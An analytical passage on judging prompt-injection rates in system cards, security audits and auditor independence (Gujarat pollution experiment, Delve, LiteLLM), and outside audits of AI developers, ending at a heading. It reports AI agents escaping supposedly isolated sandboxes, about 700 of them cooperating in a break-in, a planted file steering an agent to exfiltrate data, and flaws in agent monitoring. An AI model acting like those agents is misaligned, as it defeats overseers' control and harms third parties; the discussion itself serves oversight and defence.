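Liang and colleagues tested AgentXploit on 72 publicly known vulnerabilities in 12 open-source agent projects, without telling it where the flaws were. It found and exploited an average of 59.3% of them over three runs. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reached 38.4% with the same underlying model, and 46.3% when its budget of tokens (the units of text a model processes) was similar to AgentXploit's. Part of AgentXploit's lead therefore came from using more tokens.

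A clean report from such a tool does not rule out flaws, since AgentXploit failed on about two in five flaws that were known to exist. The tool could do worse on unknown flaws, because these were made public between 2023 and 2025 and the model may have seen descriptions of some of them in training.

### Reading the rates in system cards

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, a report on its capabilities and safety tests. Some cards include success rates for prompt injection. These rates depend heavily on the test, and Claude Opus 4.5 has several very different ones. The first three rows below come from Dziemian and colleagues, and the rest come from a Gray Swan benchmark reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

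| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Share of all competition attempts that worked | 0.5% |
| Share of 2,679 selected attacks that worked, each of which had beaten at least one model | 2.5% |
| Share of competition scenarios in which at least one attempt worked | 35.1% |
| Strong attacks, 1 attempt | 4.7% |
| Strong attacks, 10 attempts | 33.6% |
| Strong attacks, 100 attempts | 63% |

The number of attempts makes the most visible difference to the success rate. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one would succeed 38% of the time in ten attempts and more than 99% of the time in a hundred. The reported rates are lower, especially for a hundred attempts, probably because some targets withstand almost any number of attempts while others are compromised quickly.

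Newer models resist hidden instructions better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes figures from Anthropic's comparison of models on a Gray Swan benchmark for these attacks. Against Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. The 15-attempt rate was 5.5% for its predecessor Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The 2.0% can't be compared with the 33.6% for Opus 4.5, because the benchmark and the number of attempts differ.

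Readers should also find out whether the attacker adapted to the model. Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker who could see the model's responses and revise the attack did better than one who made the same number of independent attempts. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 reports the fixed benchmark separately from tests with adaptive attackers.

The third thing to check is what the agent was doing and which safeguards were on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, as cited by the blog SuperAlign, reports that no attack on a coding agent succeeded in 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. The coding result is some reassurance for a company whose agent only writes code,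 but not for one whose agent also operates a browser.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample, the 3/n rule would put the 95% upper limit on the share of new scenarios in which an attack succeeds at about 2.3%. The result also applies to Anthropic's own software, so a company that runs the model in a different program can't assume it has the same protection.

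Comparisons between developers need particular care. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to resist GPT-Red and describes it as its most robust model so far. But in the comparison from Anthropic's card, GPT-5.6 Sol barely improved on GPT-5.5, from 20.8% to 20.0%. Resistance to GPT-Red may carry over only weakly to the benchmark's attacks, or the tests may have used different settings. OpenAI uses GPT-Red for evaluation as well as training, so outside attacks are a useful check on its results. They are also a useful check on Anthropic's comparison, because Anthropic is a competitor and came out ahead in it.

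In September 2026 OpenAI added a caveat to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The caveat concerns tests of the model's alignment, but it applies equally to tests in which no prompt injection succeeds.

### Whether a low rate justifies deployment

The case for deploying an agent with an attack success rate of 2% is that people fall for tricks too, as the phishing trial at UC San Diego Health showed. However, an agent may read thousands of outside texts a day, and all copies of a model share its weaknesses, so an attacker who finds one text that works can use it on every customer with that model.

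If the company's agents read a planted instruction 1,000 times, and each attempt had an independent 0.2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 86%. But attempts aren't independent, since some texts never work and others work most of the time. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An attacker can test texts in private and plant only one that usually works, so the average rate may greatly understate the danger.

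Developers don't claim to have eliminated the problem. Gizmodo's *OpenAI's Outlook on AI Browser Security Is Bleak* reports that OpenAI thinks it will probably never be fully solved. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk.

How low the rate must be depends on what a hijacked agent could do. If the agent only drafts text that a person checks, 2% may be acceptable. If it holds keys to production systems and one leak would be disastrous, even 0.2% is too high unless something other than the model prevents the leak. Dziemian and colleagues likewise call for defences in the system around the model, including designs that keep untrusted text from steering the agent's actions.

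The company's claim about the package mirror assumes that an attacker can run any code inside the sandbox, so a low injection rate is no evidence that the claim is true. A low rate means only that fewer attacks will reach the sandbox, which is still a good reason to choose a robust model. VentureBeat reports a case in which a planted file made an agent send data out through a domain that its sandbox allowed. The company should therefore run its own planted-file test with the permitted mirror switched on, and repeat it whenever the model changes. Anthropic released Opus 5 about two months after Opus 4.8, so a customer who receives an injection rate should check that it is for the model the agent now uses.

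## Outside audit and the independence of the auditor

A customer who receives a company's test results has only the company's word that someone ran the tests, chose them fairly and reported the failures. In an outside audit, a separate body checks the company's claims and gives an opinion that others can rely on.

An outside auditor is less likely to share the staff's assumptions. The auditor's findings are also useful to people outside the company. A company can't let a thousand customers inspect its developers' laptops, but it can let one auditor in and send them all the result. The customers then depend on the auditor's skill and honesty, so they need to know who picked the auditor and who pays.

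### SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates

In the United States, business customers of a software company usually ask for a SOC 2 report, which only an independent accounting firm may issue. SOC, short for System and Organization Controls, is a family of audit reports defined by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A type I report covers whether the company's controls were well designed on a given date. A type II report also covers whether they operated over a period, such as six months. If a developer approved an exception to the proxy rule in March, a type I report dated 1 February could not reflect it, but a type II report for January to June might, if the auditor happened to check that laptop.

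*Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), written by an anonymous former client of the compliance company of that name, explains that the main parts of the report have different authors. The last column applies these parts to the coding agent.

| Part | Who provides it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's report | The auditor | The opinion, with the systems and dates it covers |
| Management's assertion | The company | A signed statement that the rest of the company's text is accurate |
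| System description | The company | An account of the agent, its sandbox and the proxy |
| Controls, tests and results | The company lists the controls; the auditor designs the tests and records the results | "The proxy permits only approved hosts"; the auditor read the settings and found no exceptions |

A customer should compare these parts with one another. A SOC 2 audit covers security as standard, and a company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. DeepDelver describes a report in which management claimed all five, but the auditor's tests covered only security.

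ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. Before issuing a certificate, a certification body checks that the organisation has a working process for assessing its risks, choosing controls and reviewing them, within a stated scope. The certificate is evidence that someone at the company is responsible for deciding whether agents need a sandbox, but it contains no test results, so a customer can't tell from it whether the sandbox works.

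### How a leaky sandbox passes an audit

Suppose the company includes this control in its SOC 2 report: "Agents reach the network through a proxy that permits only approved hosts, and a manager approves every change to the list." The auditor reads the proxy's settings, watches an engineer try and fail to open an outside website, and checks 25 of the year's changes to the list, finding that a manager approved them all. The auditor records no exceptions and gives a clean opinion, which is honest and correct.

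The laptop's resolver forwards name lookups to any server, and the mirror fetches missing packages from a public site. Both let data out of the sandbox. The auditor didn't test either route because the company hadn't listed a control for it. The control that the auditor did test passed, even though the sandbox doesn't keep data in, which is what customers care about.

The company could prevent this by using the checkable version of its claim as the control. The auditor would then have to look for evidence about every route, and could start by repeating the company's four tests, including the negative ones. Few companies have a reason to word a control this way, because they would be much more likely to fail it.

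Some controls go untested only because nothing triggers them during the audit period. If the company promises to cancel a leaked key within an hour and no key leaks all year, the auditor can only record that there was no occasion to test the promise. A drill with a dummy key would let the auditor test it.

Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* lists questions a customer should ask about any SOC 2 report, including whether it covers the systems the customer depends on, how old the testing is and what has changed since. For the coding agent, the customer should also check whether the mirror is in scope. If another firm runs the mirror, the auditor may have left it out and referred readers to that firm's own report.

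### Why the client's choice of auditor matters

Even a well-worded control is little use if the auditor would rather not find a problem. In most audit markets, the audited organisation chooses the auditor, pays the fee and receives the report. An auditor known to be strict may lose clients to one known to be lenient. An auditor who skips the measurements can also charge less, and a client that wants a clean report may not mind.

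Auditors also have reasons to be honest, since they can lose their licences and a scandal can ruin their firm. Whether these reasons outweigh the others depends on how likely anyone is to discover a false report. A customer who sees only the report usually can't tell whether it is false.

Some evidence on this comes from finance. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives, so they tried one themselves.

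### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires an auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the water and air, and reports to the state regulator. Audit teams must be recertified every two years, a firm may audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and a firm that files false reports can lose its certification. Despite these safeguards, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told researchers that the results were unreliable.

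Audit prices were further evidence that some auditors were not taking all the measurements they reported. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, would have cost roughly 40,000.

The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions during the audit years 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new arrangement and left 240 under the old one. The new arrangement had four parts:

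- The researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the result.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings had matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

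Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took unannounced readings at some plants under the old arrangement. Comparing these with the auditors' reports showed that 29% of the audits there had falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of the false values were just under the limit. Under the new arrangement, false reports of compliance were 23 percentage points less common, a reduction of about 80%.

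Audit firms reported more truthfully about plants that could neither choose nor pay them, even when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself. This comparison was possible because 15 of the 34 firms worked under both arrangements in the second year. The difference therefore did not come from better auditors joining the new arrangement.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at 408 plants, some from each group. Average pollution was also lower under the new arrangement, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). The dirtiest plants made most of the reduction, probably because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit.

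The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because every plant in the new arrangement got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part supports the others. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the back-checks. Random assignment alone would do little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring.

### What carries over to security

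Security auditors work under the same basic arrangement as the Gujarat auditors did, so there is good reason to expect some of the same pressure. We can't tell from the experiment how much. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors, so we can't conclude that 29% of SOC 2 reports are false.

Back-checks would work well for some security claims. Two weeks after the audit, a second firm could repeat the connection test without notice on a random fifth of the laptops the auditor tested. If each result has an independent 20% chance of selection, an auditor who invented ten results would have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of having at least one of them checked. The laptops may have changed since the audit, so the second firm would need a tamper-evident record of their settings on that day. Otherwise, an update that a developer installed later could make an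 honest auditor's results look false.

An opinion that a control is well designed is harder to back-check than a pollution reading, because two competent auditors may honestly disagree. A pollution reading is also much closer to the harm that people want to prevent. Less waste in the river means a cleaner river, but an auditor can truthfully report that the proxy rule works while data leaves through DNS lookups. Honest auditing would therefore help less in security than it did in Gujarat, unless the controls being tested are the right ones.

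The biggest obstacle is probably that no one plays the regulator's role for software companies. Gujarat's regulator could order a plant to accept an auditor and could shut it down for refusing to submit a report. SOC 2 and ISO 27001 are voluntary, and a software company can hire any qualified firm. Bank regulators come closest because they supervise attack tests, but the bank still hires the testers. A group of large customers could copy the Gujarat arrangement by contract. Each supplier would pay a fixed fee into a common fund, and the group would choose the auditor at random and pay a second firm for the back-checks. This would cost more than the present system, and suppliers would have little reason to agree unless the customers were important to them.

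### The dispute over Delve

Software companies often prepare for audits with a compliance platform, which provides standard policies and collects evidence for the auditor. Delve, an American start-up founded in 2023, said its platform could make a company compliant in days. Investors valued Delve at $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

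In March 2026 DeepDelver published an analysis of hundreds of leaked draft reports and accused Delve of fraud. It mainly alleged that Delve had written the auditors' tests and conclusions in advance and that audit firms had signed them without checking. It also alleged that Delve's platform supplied invented evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never happened.

Delve denied this. According to TechInformed, the company said on 20 March that it doesn't conduct audits or issue fake reports, that only independent licensed auditors issue the final reports and opinions, and that customers may bring their own auditor. In a video on 3 April, its two founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" based on fabricated claims and data taken out of context.

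The two sides agree that the drafts existed. After an anonymous email to clients in December 2025, Delve's chief executive acknowledged that a document with links to draft audit reports had been publicly accessible. They disagree about how the text got into the drafts and what the auditors did with it.

DeepDelver reported that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 drafts contained the same sentence about security software on employees' devices. This figure is easily misread as meaning that 493 whole reports were nearly identical, which would be a much stronger finding. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports Delve's response that most compliance platforms offer clients a fixed set of controls, so some overlap is to be expected. This is a reasonable explanation for a shared sentence in a system description.

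It is a poor explanation for shared test results. The leak included 259 drafts of type II reports, and DeepDelver says that all of them listed the same four controls as untestable because the occasion for them had never arisen. According to the drafts, none of the companies had a security incident, a departing customer or a significant change among key staff during the three months its report covered. If each company had a 95% chance of going three months without such a staff change, the chance that all 259 did would be 0.95^259, or about two in a million. The wording almost certainly came from a template. DeepDelver adds that some drafts contained the auditor's conclusion before the client had described its system.

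A template with ready-made results doesn't prove that an audit was false. Delve called its templates "starting points only", and an auditor could have tested everything and corrected any wrong wording. DeepDelver replies that final reports from several clients matched the drafts except for a digital signature. If this is true of most of the final reports, it is strong evidence against the audits. Someone independent would have to compare the final reports with the auditors' working papers, which record who tested what and when, to settle this.

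DeepDelver is a party to the dispute, which is a reason to read its account with caution. The author's employer lost deals over its experience with Delve. The author also admits that the employer adopted policies it knew were inaccurate and kept quiet when Delve's software falsely reported a penetration test to a customer. This admission is more believable because it reflects badly on the author, and it shows that a client can want a convenient report as much as the firm that sells it.

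According to DeepDelver, Delve steered clients to its preferred auditors, and two audit firms handled over 99% of its clients in the preceding six months. If so, each firm risked losing far more than one client by being strict. DeepDelver also says that Delve cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000 and added an ISO 27001 certification and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the full $6,000 had gone to the test, it would have paid only $30 an hour. As in Gujarat, a price below the cost of the work is a reason to ask whether the work will be done.

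Delve later offered its customers free repeat audits and independent penetration tests. These would be informative if Delve's customers, or better still those customers' own customers, chose the auditor. The start-up investor Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, which one founder described as "parting ways". The Tech's article of 9 April mentions no finding by a court, a regulator or the AICPA, so the accusations should be treated as unproven.

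### Malware in LiteLLM

A few days after the accusations appeared, Delve's client LiteLLM had a serious security incident. LiteLLM is a widely used gateway that passes requests from an application to different AI models. Apostol reports in *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach* that LiteLLM's website advertised SOC 2 type II and ISO 27001 certification, for which Delve was responsible.

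On 24 March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. The versions stayed available for about 40 minutes. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they contained code to collect passwords, cloud keys and other credentials from any machine that installed them and send them to a site with a name similar to LiteLLM's. An outside company, FutureSearch, first reported the malware to PyPI.

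*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) gives the LiteLLM founders' explanation of the attack. LiteLLM's build system ran a security scanner called Trivy without specifying which version to use, so it picked up a compromised one. The scanner ran in the same environment as the rest of the build, which included the long-lived keys for publishing releases, and the attackers took those keys and used them.

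The malware alone doesn't show that LiteLLM's audit was false, though many readers connected it with the accusations against Delve. An auditor gives an opinion on listed controls during a past period, so a company can pass an honest audit and be hacked the next month. The scanner may have been outside the audit's scope, or the weak settings may have appeared after the period ended. LiteLLM believes the incident was part of a wider attack through Trivy. If so, the attack might have hit a company with an excellent auditor in the same way.

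LiteLLM's actual SOC 2 report would be better evidence. If it listed a control such as "publishing keys expire after each release", and the auditor recorded that the control had worked at a time when the keys were permanent, then the auditor tested it carelessly or not at all. If the report listed no control over publishing keys, the audit may have been honest but irrelevant to this attack.

LiteLLM has since moved to another compliance platform, Vanta. Dholakia announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that the company was also looking for independent auditors, and LiteLLM now says that an updated SOC 2 type II report is available. But LiteLLM still chose the platform, and a customer would learn more about the new audit from the list of controls and tests than from the change of supplier.

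If the company's mirror had picked up the new version of LiteLLM within those 40 minutes and a coding agent had installed it, the malware would have run inside the sandbox from the running example and found any keys stored there. But a working network rule would have blocked the upload, because the destination wasn't the mirror. A customer would have benefited from that rule whether or not anyone had certified it.

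### Whether audits reduce breaches

Sellers of audits often suggest that certified companies suffer fewer breaches. Insurers could test this by comparing breach rates among companies with and without a certificate, since they can ask customers about certificates and they see the claims. Government surveys can also ask about certificates and breaches. However, such a comparison can't by itself show that the audits prevented any breaches.

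Selection makes it hard to tell whether certification prevents breaches, because companies that seek a certificate differ from those that don't. Suppose that careful companies have a 1% chance of a breach each year and careless ones 5%, and that certification changes neither figure. If 80% of certified companies are careful and only 30% of the others are, then 1.8% of certified companies will have a breach each year, compared with 3.8% of the rest. An insurer would see a breach rate among certified companies less than half that of the others, even though certification had prevented no breaches.

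The insurer could still use this figure, because it only needs to know which companies are likely to file a claim, and it can offer certified companies a discount. But a company deciding whether to pay for an audit needs to know what the audit would change.

Selection can also hide a real benefit. Many companies get certified because large customers demand it, and companies with large customers may attract more attackers. Certified companies may also keep better logs and so discover breaches that others would miss. Adjusting for size and industry helps with some of this, but nobody has a good measure of how careful a company was before the audit.

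The Gujarat experiment avoided the problem by assigning the new arrangement at random, and found that better audits led to lower emissions. For security, an insurer could offer free audits to a random half of the companies that want one and compare the two groups' claims. If 2% of companies normally have a breach each year and audits cut that to 1%, the trial would need about 2,300 companies in each group, followed for a year, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

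A smaller trial could measure something every company has, as Duflo and colleagues did with emissions. Testers who don't know which companies had the audit could try to get a dummy key out of each company's sandbox and record how many routes worked. This would show whether the audit had led companies to close those routes, which can't be learned from a certificate or a year without a known breach. It wouldn't measure how many breaches the audit prevents, since attackers may never use those routes.

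## Outside audit of AI developers and their agents

An audit of the company that uses the coding agent doesn't cover the AI developer that trained the agent's model. The developer makes its own security claims. It may claim, for example, that the sandboxes where it tests unreleased models can connect to nothing outside except a package mirror. OpenAI made much the same assumption until its agents broke into Hugging Face. The victims of such a failure may have no contract with the developer, so they can't ask for evidence in advance as a customer can.

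*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors verify frontier AI developers' claims about safety and security on everyone's behalf, and compare the developers' practices with relevant standards. It defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems at most a year behind the best. The auditors would need deep access to information that isn't public. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, behaviour the developer didn't intend, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

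The proposal rests on the view that publishing more information wouldn't be enough, because many of the relevant details are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret. Some of the co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, non-profit or commercial groups that already evaluate AI developers and would gain from more demand for audits.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, the auditor sees more firsthand and takes less on trust.

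AAL-1 (limited assurance) is an audit of one system. The auditor can send requests to several versions of the model, read the model's written reasoning, and switch safety filters on and off. For most other information, the auditor relies on a few internal documents and the developer's written statements. This is enough to find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, basic failures of the safeguards, and glaring gaps between policies and documentation. It won't reveal an undisclosed system, a rule that staff ignore, or deliberate concealment. An AAL-1 auditor checking the mirror claim would probably read a document that describes the sandboxes as isolated, but would have no way to test this by trying to send a packet out of one.

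At AAL-2, moderate assurance, the auditor also gets partial access to the inside of the system, samples of training and test logs, records of how the developer uses its computing power, and information about past incidents. The auditor interviews staff from several departments and checks most or all of the developer's safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. By repeating some of the developer's tests, the auditor can find out whether the developer ran them as described or reported only the favourable ones.

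An audit of this kind in June 2026 could have exposed OpenAI's false assumption if the auditor had spoken to the internal team that had already seen agents with forbidden internet access. AAL-2 assumes that the areas the auditor samples resemble the rest and that nobody is actively deceiving the auditor, so the auditor could easily miss a single open test environment among many.

AAL-3, high assurance, gives the auditor full access to all models, continuous access to internal communications about safety, and authority to examine any system or decision and interview anyone relevant. The auditor also checks the developer's accounts of its computing power to make sure they omit no large training run. Such an audit should uncover most concealment, but it could miss a sophisticated deception in which someone has tampered with the monitoring itself, or hardware compromised before delivery.

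AAL-4, very high assurance, is for cases where the auditor must assume that the developer will cheat if it can. Several independently chosen teams make unannounced inspections, the computers keep logs that nobody can alter without detection, and the hardware produces signed statements about what it is running. Auditors also take sample chips apart to look for tampering. This should detect fairly small hidden training runs, though a completely new method of evasion might still work. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need such audits to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

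| Level | Typical length | Rough cost | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

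The costs are rough estimates, and the dates for the top two levels assume that large investments begin soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

They consider AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible, partly because nobody can yet account reliably for all of a developer's computing power, and partly because auditors would need to study a developer's most valuable secrets without being able to leak them. Researchers have tried secure hardware that protects both sides during a test, but only on small systems that weren't in production. AAL-4 also depends on formally verified tools for tracing what the hardware has done. AAL-3 faces organisational obstacles too, because it requires several accredited auditors and money from someone other than the developer. The estimate of early 2027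 looks optimistic, because evaluators were still negotiating in November 2026 over which employees they could talk to.

### Why audit the whole organisation

An auditor can be right about the system it examined and still give a misleading picture of the developer. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it happens.

- The auditor examines the best-known product while a riskier system runs elsewhere in the company. An audit of ChatGPT would have revealed nothing about the sandboxes from which OpenAI's agents escaped.
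- The model stays the same but its surroundings change. Somebody adds a tool or relaxes a filter, and the earlier test results no longer apply.
- Each component is safe by itself but the combination isn't, as with the two seemingly harmless software flaws in ChatGPT Agent.
- The public service is well protected, while the servers that hold the model or its training code are not. A thief who copies the model can run it without any of the safeguards that the auditor checked.

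For this reason they want auditors to look at three things together: the models and systems, the computing hardware and how the company uses it, and governance, meaning who makes decisions and how. Knowing about governance helps an auditor judge the other evidence. For example, if the employee who wrote a safety document needed it finished before a launch, the auditor has reason to check it more closely.

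METR (2025) planned to assess the risk of losing control of AI for each company as a whole instead of for a single model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites the Hugging Face incident to argue for the same change. Outsiders have usually tested the final version of a model, but the problem in that incident arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to an alert.

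The drawback of auditing a whole organisation is that judgements about it are harder to refute. "The company has a sound safety culture" is about as vague as "our network is safe", and an auditor could support it with interviews and policy documents alone. ISO 27001 certificates have a similar weakness. The audit would avoid this only if it broke such judgements down into testable claims, such as "every test environment failed to contact an outside server this morning".

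### Conclusions that lapse

Brundage and colleagues want every audit conclusion to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers reach the system. If a condition changed materially, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until the auditor had reviewed the change. An audit of the mirror claim would lapse when an administrator gave the mirror a new function, even if the certificate had ten months left.

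They would match the frequency of checks to the speed of change. Governance might need a thorough review once or twice a year, with another after each new release or serious incident. Settings that change from day to day need automated monitoring.

Deciding which changes are material is difficult. Financial auditors have thresholds for this, but there is no agreement on how large a change in an AI model's abilities should cancel a certificate. Counting every small update would cancel every certificate within a week, while counting only new models would let a relaxed filter go unnoticed. Even new models arrive quickly. METR published its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, about two months after the release of Opus 5, so an AAL-2 audit that began with one model could easily finish after its successor was on sale.

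### METR's reviews in 2026

METR lists eight reviews of Anthropic or OpenAI between March and early November 2026, six of which covered Anthropic. In four of the eight, METR commented on parts of Anthropic's risk reports. This resembles an auditor's work on management's assertion, because the company makes the argument and an outsider judges whether it is sound. In March, a METR employee also spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

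Several companies took part in a pilot risk assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR tried not to invite striking comparisons between them, and it wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose in future. According to a reader's comment under the report, a footnote acknowledges that companies could leave at any time without anyone announcing it. If so, the public can't tell whether the companies in the report are typical or just the ones that were happy with their results.

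In the best-known case, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they initially had two days at OpenAI, which then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. In August the investigators reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

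Three people working eight hours a day for six days would have to read about eight of those items a minute to finish. The investigators therefore left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

An investigation like this differs from an ordinary audit because everyone already knows that the security claim was false. The investigators try to find out what happened and why, and can establish a good deal from logs even if they miss some things. For instance, a message in which one agent asks another for help is good evidence that the two cooperated. Showing that there were no other incidents would take a far more complete search than six days with unreliable assistants allowed. Investigators can at least test the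 assistants on events that people have already confirmed, as Anthropic did with its transcript search.

### What METR and Redwood could publish

From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each placed one researcher inside OpenAI to test the system that monitors OpenAI's own agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site, and they worked on its devices, which never left the building.

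They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they announced the results on 22 October.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI had the right to remove sensitive information. In some earlier evaluations, the reviewers could say independently what the company had removed, but in this one they could not. They said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

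These restrictions matter more for the repairs than for the flaws. Publishing the details of a flaw could help an attacker, and the summary is enough to refute any claim that the monitoring had no serious gaps. But there is only OpenAI's word that it has closed the gaps, and verifying that would take a second visit. The review also covered the monitoring only as it stood on or before 21 July, when OpenAI was still expanding it, so it can't confirm or refute OpenAI's claim that the newer monitoring would have caught the July break-in early.

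The AALs don't fit this review well. Its three-week length is typical of AAL-1, but the reviewers saw source code that an AAL-1 auditor wouldn't normally get, and they examined an internal safeguard instead of a product. Someone who knew only the level would misjudge the review, so the list of what the reviewers saw is more useful than the level.

### Anthropic's choice of Accenture

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company for an extended period. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on 12 September 2026 to admit such evaluators, and six days later the company named the consulting firm Accenture as the first. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic promises access comparable to an employee's, so that evaluators can observe models during training, follow decisions and speak directly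 to staff. Their tasks include verifying that the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists their minimum conditions. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings.

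Accenture has trouble meeting the second condition. Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group with Accenture the previous December, with about 30,000 Accenture employees to be trained on Claude. An auditor paid by its client already has a conflict of interest, but Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use Claude, so a damning report could hurt its own sales even if Anthropic never threatened to end the contract.

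A common safeguard in financial auditing limits how much of an auditor's income may come from one client, often to 10% or 15%. It would probably not catch this conflict of interest, because a large consulting firm can stay below the limit and still have a strong interest in the client's product. Brundage and colleagues also ask for strict boundaries between audits and other services. For example, Faculty's evaluators could be kept out of Accenture's Claude business and receive no pay linked to it. The open letter proposes a stricter rule that would exclude firms with significant other business altogether.

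There are some good reasons for Anthropic's choice of Accenture. The work is urgent, few organisations have enough people for it, and the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that the arrangement isn't exclusive and that Anthropic promised to name more evaluators. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now, but says a common fund or governments should provide the money in the long term. Anthropic was also in talks with METR, which would pay for its own part.

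Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Such ties are hard to avoid when so few people have the necessary skills, and Brundage and colleagues accept that some experts hold shares in the companies they would examine. They suggest that a lead auditor should hold no shares in the audited company and that everyone else should disclose theirs. METR's ties may well affect its judgement, but as far as is known it doesn't lose business when it gives a model a bad report, so its position is better than Accenture's.

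A developer can still influence an evaluator it doesn't pay. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 without payment, but that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR also needs Anthropic's permission for the next evaluation.

The companies worry that evaluators might take trade secrets to a competitor. An evaluator that works for several developers could do this unintentionally, just by remembering what it saw. Outside groups can also be hacked. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they got no sensitive information. Supervised visits and company-owned laptops are a reasonable response to these risks. Brundage and colleagues recommend similar precautions used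 in company takeovers, where a small team studies confidential files in an isolated environment. Such precautions control where evaluators can take information, but they don't justify withholding it from them.

### OpenAI's four pilots

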